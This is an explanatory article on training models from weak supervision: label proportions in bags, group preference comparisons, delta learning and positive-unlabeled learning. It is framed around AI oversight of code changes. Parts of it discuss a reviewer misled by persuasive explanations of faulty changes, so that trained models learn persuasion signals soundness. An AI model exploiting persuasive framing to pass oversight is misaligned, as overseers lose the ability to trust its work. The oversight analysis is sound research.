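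Zhang and colleagues' tests show no clear winner between this method and proportion matching. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their method reached 80% accuracy with bags of 32 and 73% with bags of 2,048, using a network called Wide ResNet. Proportion matching reached 43% with bags of 32 and ran out of memory with bags of 1,024. With another network, ResNet18, proportion matching was more accurate for bags of 32 (78% against 66%) but less accurate for bags of 2,048 (46% against 56%).

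### How many bags does it take?

The theory measures success by excess error, which is how much a model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best model in the class the developer is searching. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that, with random bags of size k, about k/b examples are enough to bring the excess error down to b if the class contains the true predictor, the rule that gives each example its real probability of being positive. Otherwise, the requirement is about k/b². Both figures leave out constants, logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the class. Busa-Fekete and colleagues put the earlier guarantee for EasyLLP, which covers more kinds of loss, at k²/b².

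Each bag contains k examples, so the developer needs about 1/b bags in the first case and 1/b² in the second, whatever the bag size. For an excess error of 0.01, that is on the order of 100 bags in the first case and 10,000 in the second. If 100 bags are enough, they would contain 1,000 changes at 10 per bag, or 10,000 at 100 per bag.

The corresponding requirement for ordinary per-example labels is about 1/b or 1/b². So an exact count for a random bag is roughly as useful as one correct label, however many examples the count covers.

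It may seem odd that a count of 100 changes should teach no more than a label on one. Suppose half of all changes are database changes and the developer must choose between two models. Model A gives database changes a 50% fault rate and website changes 10%. Model B has the two rates the other way round. Both predict 30% overall, so only chance differences in the mix of work can separate them. A bag that happens to contain 55 database changes should have 32 faults according to Model A and 28 according to Model B. The table shows how far apart the two predictions typically are, and how much the real count varies by chance:

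| Bag size | Typical gap between the predictions | Chance variation in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Both columns grow with the square root of the bag size, so a larger bag separates the models no better than a single label does. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general. For large enough bags, some problems of this kind require every algorithm to use on the order of k/b examples. The problem is easier if the candidate models predict different numbers of faults overall, because the total count can then distinguish them.

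The results in the table also depend heavily on the assumption that bags are random. A single bag of 100 database changes would distinguish Model A from Model B, because Model A predicts 50 faults, Model B predicts 10, and chance variation is about 5 at most. A supervisor who can choose the bags may therefore learn far more from a count than the theory guarantees.

The guarantees also assume that bags don't overlap and that the proportions are exact. Applebaum and colleagues show that the bags may differ in size, with the average size replacing k. They also distinguish two kinds of count when there are more than two classes. If a supervisor grades each output from 0 to 4, a record of how many outputs got each grade is much more useful than the sum of the grades. With only the sum, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of classes.

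The company's teams did not receive their changes at random, and their removal rates may not be exact. If both assumptions held, the company's 100 counts would be about as useful as 100 correct labels, which isn't many for 10,000 changes.

### Can weak models be combined into a strong one?

With per-example labels, boosting can turn a method that is only slightly better than guessing into an accurate classifier. It trains one weak classifier, gives more weight to the examples that classifier got wrong, trains another, and combines the results. Makhija and Saket (2024) prove in *Weak to Strong Learning from Aggregate Labels* that boosting doesn't carry over to counts for bags of examples, even when each bag has only two examples. They measure accuracy by the share of bags whose count the classifier gets exactly right.

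Three changes, X, Y and Z, are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the bags XY, YZ and ZX are each labelled as containing exactly one fault. Any way of labelling the changes gets at most two bags right. Yet however the developer weights the bags, some labelling gets at least two-thirds of the weight right, because there is always one that gets only the lightest bag wrong. Boosting would therefore find a new weak classifier in every round and never produce a strong one. For any accuracy from 50% up to just below 100%, Makhija and Saket's geometric construction gives a case where weak classifiers of that accuracy exist for every weighting but no classifier does noticeably better.

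In both this example and the full construction, the bags overlap and no assignment of true labels could have produced all the counts. The proof therefore rules out a general guarantee for boosting, but it doesn't show that learning fails when the counts are exact.

Makhija and Saket also prove a more useful result about merging random selections of small bags into large ones. If a classifier gets even a modest share of the large bags' counts exactly right, it must also be right on nearly all the small bags, because errors on small bags rarely cancel exactly when the bags are merged. If the classifier is right on a share α of the large bags, the developer has to merge on the order of 1/(εα²) small bags at a time to ensure that it is right on all but a share ε of the small ones. Merging requires no new judgements, because a large bag's count is the sum of the small bags' counts. The theorem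 assumes that the developer can find such a classifier, which can be computationally hard.

One test of this used artificial data and merged bags of five, up to 50 at a time, into 15,000 larger bags. The trained model got the exact count for only 33% of the large bags, but it was right on 93% of the small bags and 98% of single test examples. A model can therefore score low on large bags and still judge single examples very well.

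### How well do the methods work?

Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested their loss on handwritten digits, photographs, particle-physics data and census records, with bags of up to 512 examples. Their loss had the highest accuracy at every bag size and length of training, with the largest lead when training was short. With bags of 64, all the methods they ran were more than 80% accurate at telling animals from machines in photographs. An older method that generates artificial labels to fit the counts had scored about 65% in a comparable test.

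Applebaum and colleagues got more mixed results with the log loss. Plain proportion matching did best with small bags, and their own estimator usually did best with large ones. The exception was telling even digits from odd ones, an easy task on which proportion matching still did well. They suggest that proportion matching does well when the model can represent the truth, which agrees with the calculation above. With bags of 2,048, every method failed on all the image, physics and census tasks. The digit dataset has 60,000 training images, so bags of that size leave only 29 counts to learn from.

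Both teams chose training settings by performance on correctly labelled test examples. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but a company with only group counts could not tune its model this way.

All these experiments used random bags. The benchmark in *LLP-Bench* (Brahmbhatt, 2023) is closer to the company's situation. It contains 70 datasets built from online advertising records, and in 62 of them the examples in a bag all share the same value of some feature. These bags resemble a single team's work more than random bags do. Brahmbhatt tested nine methods on these 62 datasets.

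The strongest recent results come from combining proportion matching with guessed labels. At each step, Ma and colleagues' method uses the model's current estimates to find the most probable set of labels that exactly matches the bag's count. If one of four changes is faulty and the estimates are 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the first change is labeled "faulty" and the rest "sound". The model then trains on the guessed labels it gives a probability of at least 0.6, while still matching the proportions. With many classes, there are too many possible assignments to try individually, so the method uses a standard network-flow algorithm to find the best one.

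The table compares this method with plain proportion matching and with training on every correct label. All figures are percentages of single test images classified correctly:

| Dataset | All correct labels | New method, bags of 16 | New method, bags of 128 | Matching, bags of 16 | Matching, bags of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 96.1 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 91.6 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 79.9 | 80.3 | 73.3 | 71.3 | 25.9 |
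| House numbers (SVHN) | 97.8 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| MiniImageNet (100 classes) | 74.0 | 66.9 | 19.0 | 64.5 | 9.1 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so bags of 128 provide only about 390 sets of counts, yet these were enough to come within two points of full supervision. The method also exploits the clear structure of the images by requiring the model to give a distorted copy of an image the same label as the original. On MiniImageNet, which Ma and colleagues describe as harder and smaller, the model's early guesses are poor. Accuracy falls from 67% to 19% as the bags grow, and making the model's predictions agree with the counts doesn't prevent this.

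These are still laboratory conditions, since Ma and colleagues shuffled the images into random bags and calculated every proportion from correct labels. Image benchmarks also can't show whether long programs or scientific reports have structure that a model can exploit as easily.

### A language model's labels as two mixed bags

The two-bag method also works without teams or batches, because any unreliable labeller sorts examples into two piles that can serve as the bags. For the reviewer with random errors, half of the rejected examples are faulty, as are about 16% of the passed ones. Someone who knows those two proportions can train a model on the piles without treating each verdict as correct.

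*Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) applied this to a language model's own labels. The language model first sorts texts into a "positive" pile and a "negative" pile. The researchers estimate the true share of positives in each pile from just 50 correctly labelled examples. They then train a classifier on the two piles with the equations for mixed bags, adding a penalty when the estimated loss falls below zero. The new classifier sorts all the texts again, ideally into purer piles, and the cycle repeats five times. If the piles became completely pure, the method would become ordinary training on correct labels.

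They tested it on six tasks. The one closest to AI oversight was deciding whether a chatbot's answer is safe. On that task, ordinary training on the language model's labels did poorly, as did two other methods for cleaning up labels, while the two-pile method improved from round to round. Its final accuracy with 50 correct labels was close to its accuracy with the exact proportions. This is a little surprising, because 25 labels per pile would leave a standard error of up to ten percentage points in each estimate.

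On three harder tasks, Asano and colleagues compared the two-pile method with asking a language model to criticise and revise its own answers. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, self-criticism helped slightly in classifying the sentiment of posts about COVID-19 but worsened results for patents and molecules. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 started well but did not improve. The two-pile method improved results on all three tasks, including molecules, where initial accuracy was only about 55%.

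However, the method needs somewhat informative labels to start with. If the two piles contain nearly the same share of positives, the equations again divide by a number close to zero. In the fake-news task, the method gained little from one small model's labels, which were about 60% accurate. Asano and colleagues also tested only classification and have not used the refined labels to train a language model's behaviour.

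The method still assumes that a faulty example looks the same in both piles. A language model's mistakes are unlikely to be purely random, so the improvements suggest that the method can work when this assumption is partly violated. But it would not correct the persuadable reviewer's labels. Even with the exact proportions of faulty changes, 100% in the rejected pile and 11% in the other, all the information about faults comes from the rejected pile, which contains no persuasive changes. The model would still learn that persuasive changes are sound. A random sample of 50 correct labels would probably include four or five of the persuasive faults, but the method uses those labels only to estimate the two proportions.

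## When does one group judgement teach more than one unreliable label?

A model learns about as much from an exact count for a random bag as from one correct label. But in AI oversight, the alternative to a count is often labels from someone like the reviewer who misjudges 30% of the changes. A rough calculation suggests that a model learns as much from one exact count as from about seven of this reviewer's labels. The calculation ignores the constants in the theory, so it illustrates the comparison but doesn't predict how a particular model will perform.

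### The exchange rate

Suppose a developer must choose between two predictors. Both predict that 30% of all changes are faulty, but their predictions for individual changes differ. Let d be the difference between their predictions for a given change, and let D be the average of d². In the case of Models A and B, one predicts a fault rate of 50% for database changes and 10% for website changes, and the other predicts the reverse, so d is always 0.4 or −0.4 and D is 0.16.

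A judgement helps the developer choose between the two predictors if they imply different expected answers and the difference is clear despite random variation. A simple measure of the judgement's information is the squared difference between the expected answers, divided by the variance of the answer due to chance. If each judgement carries twice as much information, the developer needs half as many.

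| Judgement | Squared gap | Chance variance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact label | D | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 4.8D |
| One exact count of a random bag of k | kD | 0.21k | 4.8D |
| One label with 30% random flips | 0.4² × D = 0.16D | 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.24 | 0.66D |

In a random bag, the differences between the predictors partly cancel, so the squared gap grows only in proportion to k, as the variance does. For the unreliable label, the flips shrink every gap to 0.4 of its size, and the reviewer rejects 42% of changes instead of 30%. Dividing 4.8 by 0.66 gives about 7.25, slightly more than the earlier figure of 6.25 because, at a base rate of 30%, the flips also make the label more variable.

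Busa-Fekete and colleagues analyse the same choice between two predictors. For each bag, they note which predictor predicts a higher fault count, and how far the actual count is above or below the midpoint between the two predicted counts. They then add up these distances over all the bags to find which predictor fits better.

If the predictors also differ in the overall share of faults they predict, the total count separates them much faster. Suppose one predicts 30% and the other 40%. For a single exact label, the gap is 0.1 and the chance variation is nearly 0.5. For a bag of 100, the gap is 10 faults and the chance variation is about 5. One count therefore distinguishes the two rates about as well as a hundred exact labels. But a developer who already knows the base rate doesn't need the count for this purpose.

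The figure of seven also assumes that errors are random. When labels have systematic errors, an exact count can be worth more than any number of them. Even after correction, the persuadable reviewer's labels give estimated fault rates of 0% for persuasive changes and 35% for the others, when the true rates are 60% and 25%. Both pairs of rates give 30% overall, and no number of labels from this reviewer would favour the true pair. Suppose the company divides its 10,000 changes at random into 100 batches and somehow gets an exact count of the faults in each. Together, the counts would separate the two pairs by more than five times the chance variation.

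### How accurate must the count be?

Few supervisors can give an exact count. Suppose the reported count is off by a random amount that has nothing to do with the bag's contents, with standard deviation s. The variance of the report rises from 0.21k to 0.21k + s², so the developer needs

1 + s²/(0.21k)

times as many bags. The count and the unreliable label break even when this factor reaches 7.25, at s ≈ 1.15√k:

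| Bag size | Break-even error, in changes | Break-even error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 36 |
| 100 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 3.6 |

Almost any honest attempt at counting the faults in a bag of 10 would be accurate enough, but for a bag of 1,000 the supervisor has to know the share of faults to within a few percentage points, because random bags of that size differ so little from one another.

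A group count exactly breaks even with one unreliable label when the supervisor can count faults only by judging the changes one by one. Suppose the supervisor gets 30% of these judgements wrong at random, adds up the rejections and corrects the total for the known error rate. For a group of k changes, the error in the corrected total has a standard deviation of 1.15√k. A count made this way from 100 changes is therefore worth no more than one of the 100 verdicts that went into it.

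A group judgement therefore needs some source of accuracy that the single judgements lack. If the supervisor's only evidence about the group is a series of guesses about its members, the developer should keep the individual guesses rather than combine them into one group judgement.

### Cost per judgement, per example and per hour

An exact count teaches about seven times as much as one of the reviewer's labels, so counts are better when judgements are scarce. They are much worse when examples are scarce, because the reviewer's labels on 100 changes teach as much as about 14 exact labels, while one exact count of the same 100 changes teaches about as much as one. A company with only a few hundred changes to learn from should not group them into large bags.

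The supervisor's time is usually the scarce resource. An exact count is worth about seven labels, which take a little over an hour if the reviewer spends ten minutes per change, so the count is the better use of time if it takes less than that. The size of the bag matters only because it affects how long the count takes and how accurate it is. To count a bag of 100 in that time, a supervisor would have to read each change in about 44 seconds and still get the total right. If the count has a random error of five points, it is worth only about three labels and has to be finished in about half an hour. A count that already exists in the company's records takes almost no time to get, so it is easily the better choice.

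People can sometimes count faster than they can label. In *Counting with the Crowd* (2012), Marcus, Karger and colleagues paid online workers one cent per task to help estimate the share of items with some property, such as photographs that showed men. Some workers labelled each item, in batches of up to 20. Others saw up to 150 items at once and answered a question such as "About how many are male?"

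For photographs, counting estimated the true share to within 1% with as little as a tenth of the work of labelling. This is partly because the batches are larger and partly because there is less repetition. In one example, labelling 500 photographs takes 250 tasks, with ten photographs per task and five workers checking each one. Counting them in batches of 75 takes seven tasks.

For short social media posts, the result reversed, and labelling items singly worked better than estimating from a batch. Marcus and colleagues suggest that people can take in many pictures at a glance but have to read each piece of text. Computer programs and scientific reports are much longer than social media posts, so a supervisor probably can't save time by skimming a hundred of them. The workers in the study were also estimating one overall share, which is easier than training a model to judge single items.

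### A supervisor who always answers "30%"

If the base rate is 30%, a supervisor can look very accurate by answering 30% for every bag. The number of faults in a random bag of 100 typically differs from 30 by only 4.6, well under the break-even error of 11. But these answers contain no information about which changes are faulty.

The break-even formula fails here because it requires the supervisor's error to be independent of the bag. This supervisor's error equals the difference between the bag's count and the average, which is the only part of the count the model could have learned from.

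A better test is the correlation between the reported counts and the true ones. In the simple model used here, the square of this correlation gives the value of a reported count as a fraction of the value of an exact label. Giving the same count every time scores zero. The break-even count has a correlation of 0.37 whatever the bag size, and so does the reviewer's verdict on a single change, so each is worth 0.14, or about one-seventh, of an exact label. One group judgement therefore teaches more than one label if the supervisor's counts correlate with the true counts across random bags more strongly than the supervisor's labels correlate with the true labels across single examples.

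A quality check for estimates of an overall share can make this problem worse. Marcus and colleagues weighted each worker by how close the worker's average answer was to everyone else's, and dropped those more than 14 points away. This removed careless workers and improved some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. But the check would also give full weight to someone who always answered 30%, if everyone else's answers averaged about 30%.

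Their defence against workers who agree on a false answer is more useful for oversight. They proposed hiding a varying number of items with known labels in each batch and subtracting them from the worker's count. Suppose a supervisor reports 40 faults in every batch of 100 changes. If a batch contains 5 planted faults, the report implies 35 faults among the other 95 changes, or 37%. If it contains 20, the report implies 20 among 80, or 25%. An honest count would rise with the number of planted faults, keeping the corrected rate about the same, so this much variation is suspicious. If half of every batch consists of known items, the developer needs twice as many batches. The check also works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as real ones.

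### Choosing bags that differ

The calculation so far has used random bags, which are close to the worst case for a group judgement. If a developer instead sorts changes so that the two predictors disagree in the same direction throughout a bag, the differences no longer cancel. The squared gap then grows with k² instead of k, and one exact count can be worth as much as k exact labels.

For a bag of 100 database changes, Models A and B differ by 40 faults, so an error of 11 in the count would hardly matter, and a supervisor who knows roughly how often database work goes wrong could choose between the models. However, the count provides little information about which changes are faulty. To learn that, the developer needs bags that differ in some other respect, such as the size of the changes or the experience of their authors.

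Sorting works best when each bag is almost entirely faulty or almost entirely sound. Zhang and colleagues note that one of Yu and colleagues' theoretical results supporting proportion matching assumes very pure bags. A completely pure bag of 100 changes gives 100 exact labels at once. But a developer who could sort changes that well would already have most of the ability the training is meant to provide.

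Sorted bags also need a weaker assumption than random ones. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (2026) allows bags to be formed by an unknown rule that may depend on the examples' features. Sorting by database and website work fits this assumption, because the model's input shows which kind of work a change involves. Sorting by team is riskier, because one team may be careless in a way that doesn't show in its code.

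### When the count is biased

Collecting more bags reduces random counting errors but not a bias that every bag shares. Some biases do little harm. If a supervisor adds five percentage points to every proportion, the model's predictions will all be about five points too high, but the model will still rank the changes correctly. In RLHF, training depends on the difference between the scores of two answers, so adding the same amount to both scores has no effect. The bias matters more if the company uses a fixed cutoff, such as blocking every change with a predicted risk above 40%.

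A bias that depends on the content of the examples is much worse. Suppose 35% of both database and website changes are faulty, but database work has a bad reputation, so engineers report 45% for bags of database changes and 35% for bags of website changes. The model learns a ten-point difference that doesn't exist. Sorting the bags by type of work makes this bias more likely, because the engineers can then judge a whole bag by the reputation of that type.

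Switching from labels to counts also doesn't correct the errors of the persuadable reviewer. When asked how many changes in a batch are faulty, this reviewer wouldn't count any change with a persuasive explanation. Batches with more of these changes would get lower counts, and the model would again learn that a persuasive explanation is a sign of sound code. The exact counts that exposed this mistake would have to come from a source that the explanations can't influence.

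### Where could reliable proportions come from?

Auditing every change in a bag, the obvious way to count the faulty ones, also shows which ones they are. Reducing 100 correct labels to a single count loses about 99% of their value for training.

Auditing a sample doesn't avoid this. If an auditor examines 20 changes from a random bag of 100, the estimated share of faults has a standard error of about nine percentage points. That estimate is worth slightly more than one of the reviewer's labels but only about a fifth of an exact label, while the 20 individual results behind it are worth 20 exact labels. Reporting only the proportion makes sense when something, such as a privacy rule, prevents the auditor from releasing the individual results.

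Later outcomes are more promising, because they can reveal faults that nobody could see in advance. Online advertising already uses such outcomes, with a computer counting purchases so that nobody has to estimate them. Applebaum and colleagues describe bags of clicks from one advertising campaign or one time period.

In software, the equivalent might be the number of failures after each weekly release. The company would have to wait for the failures and have some confidence that the week's changes caused them, rather than a surge in traffic or an older fault. It would also need to put about the same effort into finding failures in every release. If engineers investigate database failures more thoroughly than website failures, the counts will have a bias that depends on what the changes contain. When engineers can trace a failure to a particular change, they have a label for that change and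 should keep it.

Population statistics are a third possibility. A hospital may know from national figures how common a disease is without knowing which of its patients have it. But one overall figure, applied to random bags, is no better than the supervisor who always answers "30%". It can correct a model that predicts too many cases overall, but it can't show which patients are ill. Statistics are much more useful when broken down by age, region or another feature the model can see, because each subgroup is then a bag with a different mix of people.

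Such figures have to describe the same population as the training examples. The fault rate in human-written code may be a poor estimate of the rate in an AI agent's code, and last year's figure for the same agent may be out of date if the agent has been trained further since.

### Comparing groups of answers

A supervisor may know that one group is better than another without knowing any proportions. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct test of this kind of feedback on language models.

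The main method, mDPO, extends DPO, which scores each answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began. Ordinary DPO widens the gap between the scores of one preferred answer and one rejected answer. mDPO takes k preferred answers and k rejected answers to the same request and widens the gap between the two groups' average scores. A second method, mIPO, also compares average scores but aims for a fixed gap. Neither method requires identifying which answers within a group are the good ones.

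The case for groups rests on averaging. Suppose one model writes better answers than another on average, but the weaker model wins 30% of single comparisons. As the groups grow, the expected difference between their total quality grows in proportion to k, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of k. If the quality of each answer is independent and follows a bell curve, the stronger model's group is better this often:

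| Answers per group | Chance that the stronger model's group is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 95% |

Wang, Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the chance of a wrong comparison stays below a limit that falls exponentially with k. The proof assumes that quality scores are bounded and answers are independent. The result would not help if the stronger model only appeared better because of a fault that the judge always overlooks.

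To test the idea, the researchers had two of Meta's models, Llama 3 70B and the smaller Llama 3 8B, write five answers to each request in a set. They labelled the 70B model's answers as preferred and the 8B model's as rejected without checking any. These labels are right on average but wrong for some pairs. They then trained Llama 3 8B on groups of one to five answers and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the resulting models.

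With these noisy labels, groups of two and three beat single answers. Larger groups generally did better, although mIPO got worse when the groups grew from four to five. To simulate labels without noise, the researchers then had GPT-4o label a fifth of the data, comparing single answers or whole groups. The advantage of groups largely disappeared, with only a slight improvement for groups of two. GPT-4o's labels also produced better models than the noisy ones did, but the difference shrank as the groups grew. In the paper's charts, wins, ties and losses each make up roughly 25–40% of these comparisons, so the effects are modest.

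This pattern fits the break-even argument, in which coarse feedback has an advantage only when the detailed labels are unreliable. But the experiment has some weaknesses as a test of oversight. A model trained on groups of three also sees three times as many answers per comparison, though this probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the extra answers helped little when GPT-4o supplied the labels. GPT-4o both supplied the "clean" labels and acted as the final judge, which may have favoured the models trained on its preferences. No person judged a group, and the noisy labels came from the known difference between the two models, so the experiment tests a way of using group information, not whether people can provide it.

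In other experiments, only group comparisons made sense. If a user asks for a random whole number between 0 and 10, no single answer is better than another, but a set of ten sevens is clearly worse than a varied set. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 3,000 pairs of number sets and tested it on 100 requests. Training with mDPO gave more evenly spread numbers than training with DPO in 80% of comparisons, and mIPO beat its single-answer version in 95%. For short fiction, groups of five raised mDPO's quality score from 10.6 to 11.5 out of 14, while groups of three raised it only to 10.7. Labelling each output separately can't express a supervisor's preference for variety or lack of bias across many outputs.

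### Using an average difference to label every pair

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) later used only a group-level fact, without training on the groups themselves. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, they assumed that a larger model's answer is better than a smaller model's in every pair. This resembles the method that labels everything in one bag "faulty" and everything in another "sound".

They started with Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training an 8-billion-parameter model. The original recipe uses answers from strong models and pays GPT-4o about $10,000 to rate them. Geng and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with those of a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5 3B, and the rejected ones with those of its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling. They trained with ordinary DPO and measured the average score on 11 benchmarks:

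| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen pairs, larger model always preferred | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen pairs, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs. If GPT-4o was always right and the disagreements were random, each label from the size rule would be worth a little over a third of a correct one. That loss matters little when the labels are free and the recipe has 271,000 requests. Having so much data may also explain why GPT-4o's labels had no overall advantage here but did in the experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues. GPT-4o's labels still helped on a test of truthfulness, where the model scored 62.4 with them and 57.7 with the size rule.

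A difference in average quality between two sources isn't always enough to improve a model. When Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version, it got worse. They suspect that DPO taught it to avoid the rejected answers, even though those were much better than its own.

Geng and colleagues' theory explains when the size rule should work. In a simple classifier, training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The errors the two teachers share cancel, and the remaining difference points, on average, towards the truth. The student improves unless the leftover errors reinforce its own mistakes strongly enough to outweigh this benefit. The theory shows that such reinforcement is rare when the teachers' errors point in random directions and the classifier has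 many features. But human supervisors and the models trained on their judgements may well share mistakes, in which case the directions are not random.

In one of their controlled experiments, they trained Llama 3.2 3B to prefer answers with three bold section headings over answers with two. The model went from about six headings per answer to 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. The labels were correct for the stated goal of more headings, but the model exaggerated the average difference between preferred and rejected answers far beyond anything in the examples. If a larger model's answers are both more accurate and more confident in tone, labels that favor the larger model reward the confidence as well as the accuracy.

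## When can confirmed cases of one kind replace labels of both kinds?

Counts and group comparisons cover both good and bad outputs, but some supervisors can confirm only the bad ones. An engineer can prove that a code change is faulty by writing a test that makes it fail, but can't prove that it is sound however many tests it passes, because it might fail the next one. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning can use this feedback by treating the confirmed faults as positive examples and combining them with unlabeled changes.

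### Why silence is not approval

Suppose engineers test the company's 10,000 changes and confirm 600 of the 3,000 faults, or one in five. If they train a model with those 600 changes marked "faulty" and the other 9,400 marked "sound", 2,400 of the "sound" labels will be wrong. Even if every change that removes a login check is faulty, the model learns that only 20% of them are, so it will label them all "sound" if it predicts the more likely label.

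If the engineers find one in five faults of every kind, the model can at least learn to rank the changes correctly. A flexible model may still fail to do so, because it can also learn accidental features that distinguish the 600 confirmed faults from the other 2,400. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in adapting a language model to one user, where treating other people's writing as bad examples also penalises good habits that everyone shares.

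### Calculating the loss on the unseen class

A developer can do better by treating the pool as a mixture of faulty and sound changes. Suppose a model rejects 480 of the 600 confirmed faults (80%) and 3,100 of all 10,000 changes. With a base rate of 30%, the pool contains 3,000 faults. If the confirmed faults are typical, the model rejects about 2,400 of these, so its other 700 rejections are sound changes. Adding the 600 faults it misses gives 1,300 mistakes. The developer can therefore estimate the model's error rate at about 13% without any confirmed sound changes.

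The same subtraction works for training, with any loss. Let p be the base rate, and define four averages:

- A is the loss on faulty changes, judged against the label "faulty".
- B is the loss on faulty changes, judged against the label "sound".
- C is the loss on sound changes, judged against the label "sound".
- U is the loss on the whole pool, judged against the label "sound".

The developer wants to minimise pA + (1 − p)C but has no sound changes from which to measure C. The pool, however, is a mixture of both classes:

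U = pB + (1 − p)C

Rearranging gives the missing part:

(1 − p)C = U − pB

The total, which the technical literature calls the PU risk, is therefore

pA + U − pB

A and B come from the confirmed faults, and U comes from the pool. If the loss simply counts mistakes, the model above has A = 0.2, B = 0.8 and U = 0.31, so the total is 0.06 + 0.31 − 0.24 = 0.13, as before.

The pool must have the same base rate as the changes the model will judge. A developer can easily break this condition by removing the confirmed faults from the pool. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found this error in many published comparisons. Without the 600 confirmed faults, the pool has 2,400 faults among 9,400 changes, which lowers its base rate from 30% to 25.5%. The formula would then estimate that wrongly rejected sound changes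 are 3.9% of all changes, when the true figure is 7%. Putting the confirmed faults back into the pool solves the problem.

### An error rate below zero

The subtraction is correct on average, but a flexible model can overfit and make the estimated error rate negative. Suppose a neural network memorises the 600 confirmed faults and passes everything else. It rejects 100% of the confirmed faults and 6% of the pool, so its estimated error rate is 0 + 0.06 − 0.30 = −24%. Its real error rate on new changes is 30%, because it misses every fault. If the loss has no upper limit, as with log loss, training can lower the estimate indefinitely by making the network more confident about the 600 memorised faults.

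Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, proposed a simple correction. The term U − pB stands for a loss on sound changes, which cannot be negative, so they replace it with zero whenever it falls below zero:

pA + max(0, U − pB)

This alone would still give the memorising network a perfect score of zero. But training uses small batches of data, and when the term goes negative on a batch, the algorithm steps in the opposite direction, which raises the term and undoes some of the memorisation. The corrected loss is slightly too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

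They demonstrated the problem by training a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 confirmed even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. With the uncorrected loss, the network started with a lower error on new digits than a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits, but finished with a higher one. With the correction, it finished with the lowest error of the three. Newer methods, such as the one in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026), still build on this correction.

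### When is one kind of label better than two?

It seems strange that a model could learn more from one kind of label than from both. The explanation is that the pool can be enormous, while confirmed examples of the second class may be scarce. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, worked out when the pool is the better source. They proved an upper bound on each method's excess error, the gap between the trained model and the best of its type. Leaving out a constant that both bounds share, they are:

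| Method | Bound on excess error |
|---|---|
| Labels of both kinds | p/√positives + (1 − p)/√negatives |
| Positives and a pool | 2p/√positives + 1/√unlabeled |

Each term is the chance variation in one average. The positives count twice in the PU bound because the method uses them for both A and B. Subtracting p/√positives from both bounds shows that the PU bound is tighter when

p/√positives + 1/√unlabeled < (1 − p)/√negatives

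Suppose the base rate is 0.2 and the developer has 1,000 positives and 100,000 unlabeled examples. The left-hand side is 0.0063 + 0.0032 = 0.0095. With 200 negatives, the right-hand side is 0.057, so PU learning wins easily. With 10,000 negatives, it is 0.008, and full labels win narrowly. The break-even point is about 7,100 negatives. An unlimited pool of unlabeled examples would raise it only to 16,000, because the 1,000 positives would then be the limiting factor.

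PU learning does best when the confirmed class is rare, because it then subtracts only a small part of the pool's loss and errors in B matter less. It therefore suits oversight if serious faults are uncommon.

Niu and colleagues tested the theorem on two overlapping clusters of artificial data, with a base rate of 0.5, 45 positives and 5 negatives. According to the formula, PU learning should outperform full labels once the unlabeled pool exceeds 45 examples. Measured error rates closely matched the theory on this data and on nine small benchmark datasets.

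A bound only limits how large the error can be, so a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Niu and colleagues argue that the comparison is still informative because they derived both bounds in the same way. Both bounds assume a known base rate and a model that isn't too flexible for the amount of data.

The comparison is also a little unfair to full labels. At a base rate of 0.2, someone who labels random changes until they have 1,000 positives will also have about 4,000 negatives. According to the theorem, they could tighten their bound by replacing these negatives with the pool, but they could use both together. The theorem is most useful to a supervisor who has few or no reliable negatives.

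### What if the "sound" labels are wrong?

The theorem assumes that every label is correct, but in oversight a "sound" label often means only that a reviewer looked at a change and found nothing wrong. If a share c of the changes marked "sound" are faulty, their average loss is cB + (1 − c)C, which has the same form as the pool's loss. These changes are therefore a second unlabeled pool, with a lower base rate of faults. Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026) use this more general setting of two mixtures in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*. Ordinary PU learning is the case where one mixture is pure.

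A developer who knows c can subtract the hidden faults as before, but pays for this in chance variation. By the same reasoning as in the theorem, the term (1 − p)/√negatives becomes

(1 − p)/(1 − c) × (1/√negatives + c/√positives)

In the example with 10,000 negatives, this term is 0.008 if all the labels are correct and 0.0117 if 10% are wrong. The corresponding figure for PU learning is 0.0095, so PU learning has the tighter bound when 10% of the labels are wrong. Its bound becomes the tighter one at an error rate of about 4%. This is a rough extension of the theorem, but it suggests that even a low error rate can cancel a small advantage from full labels.

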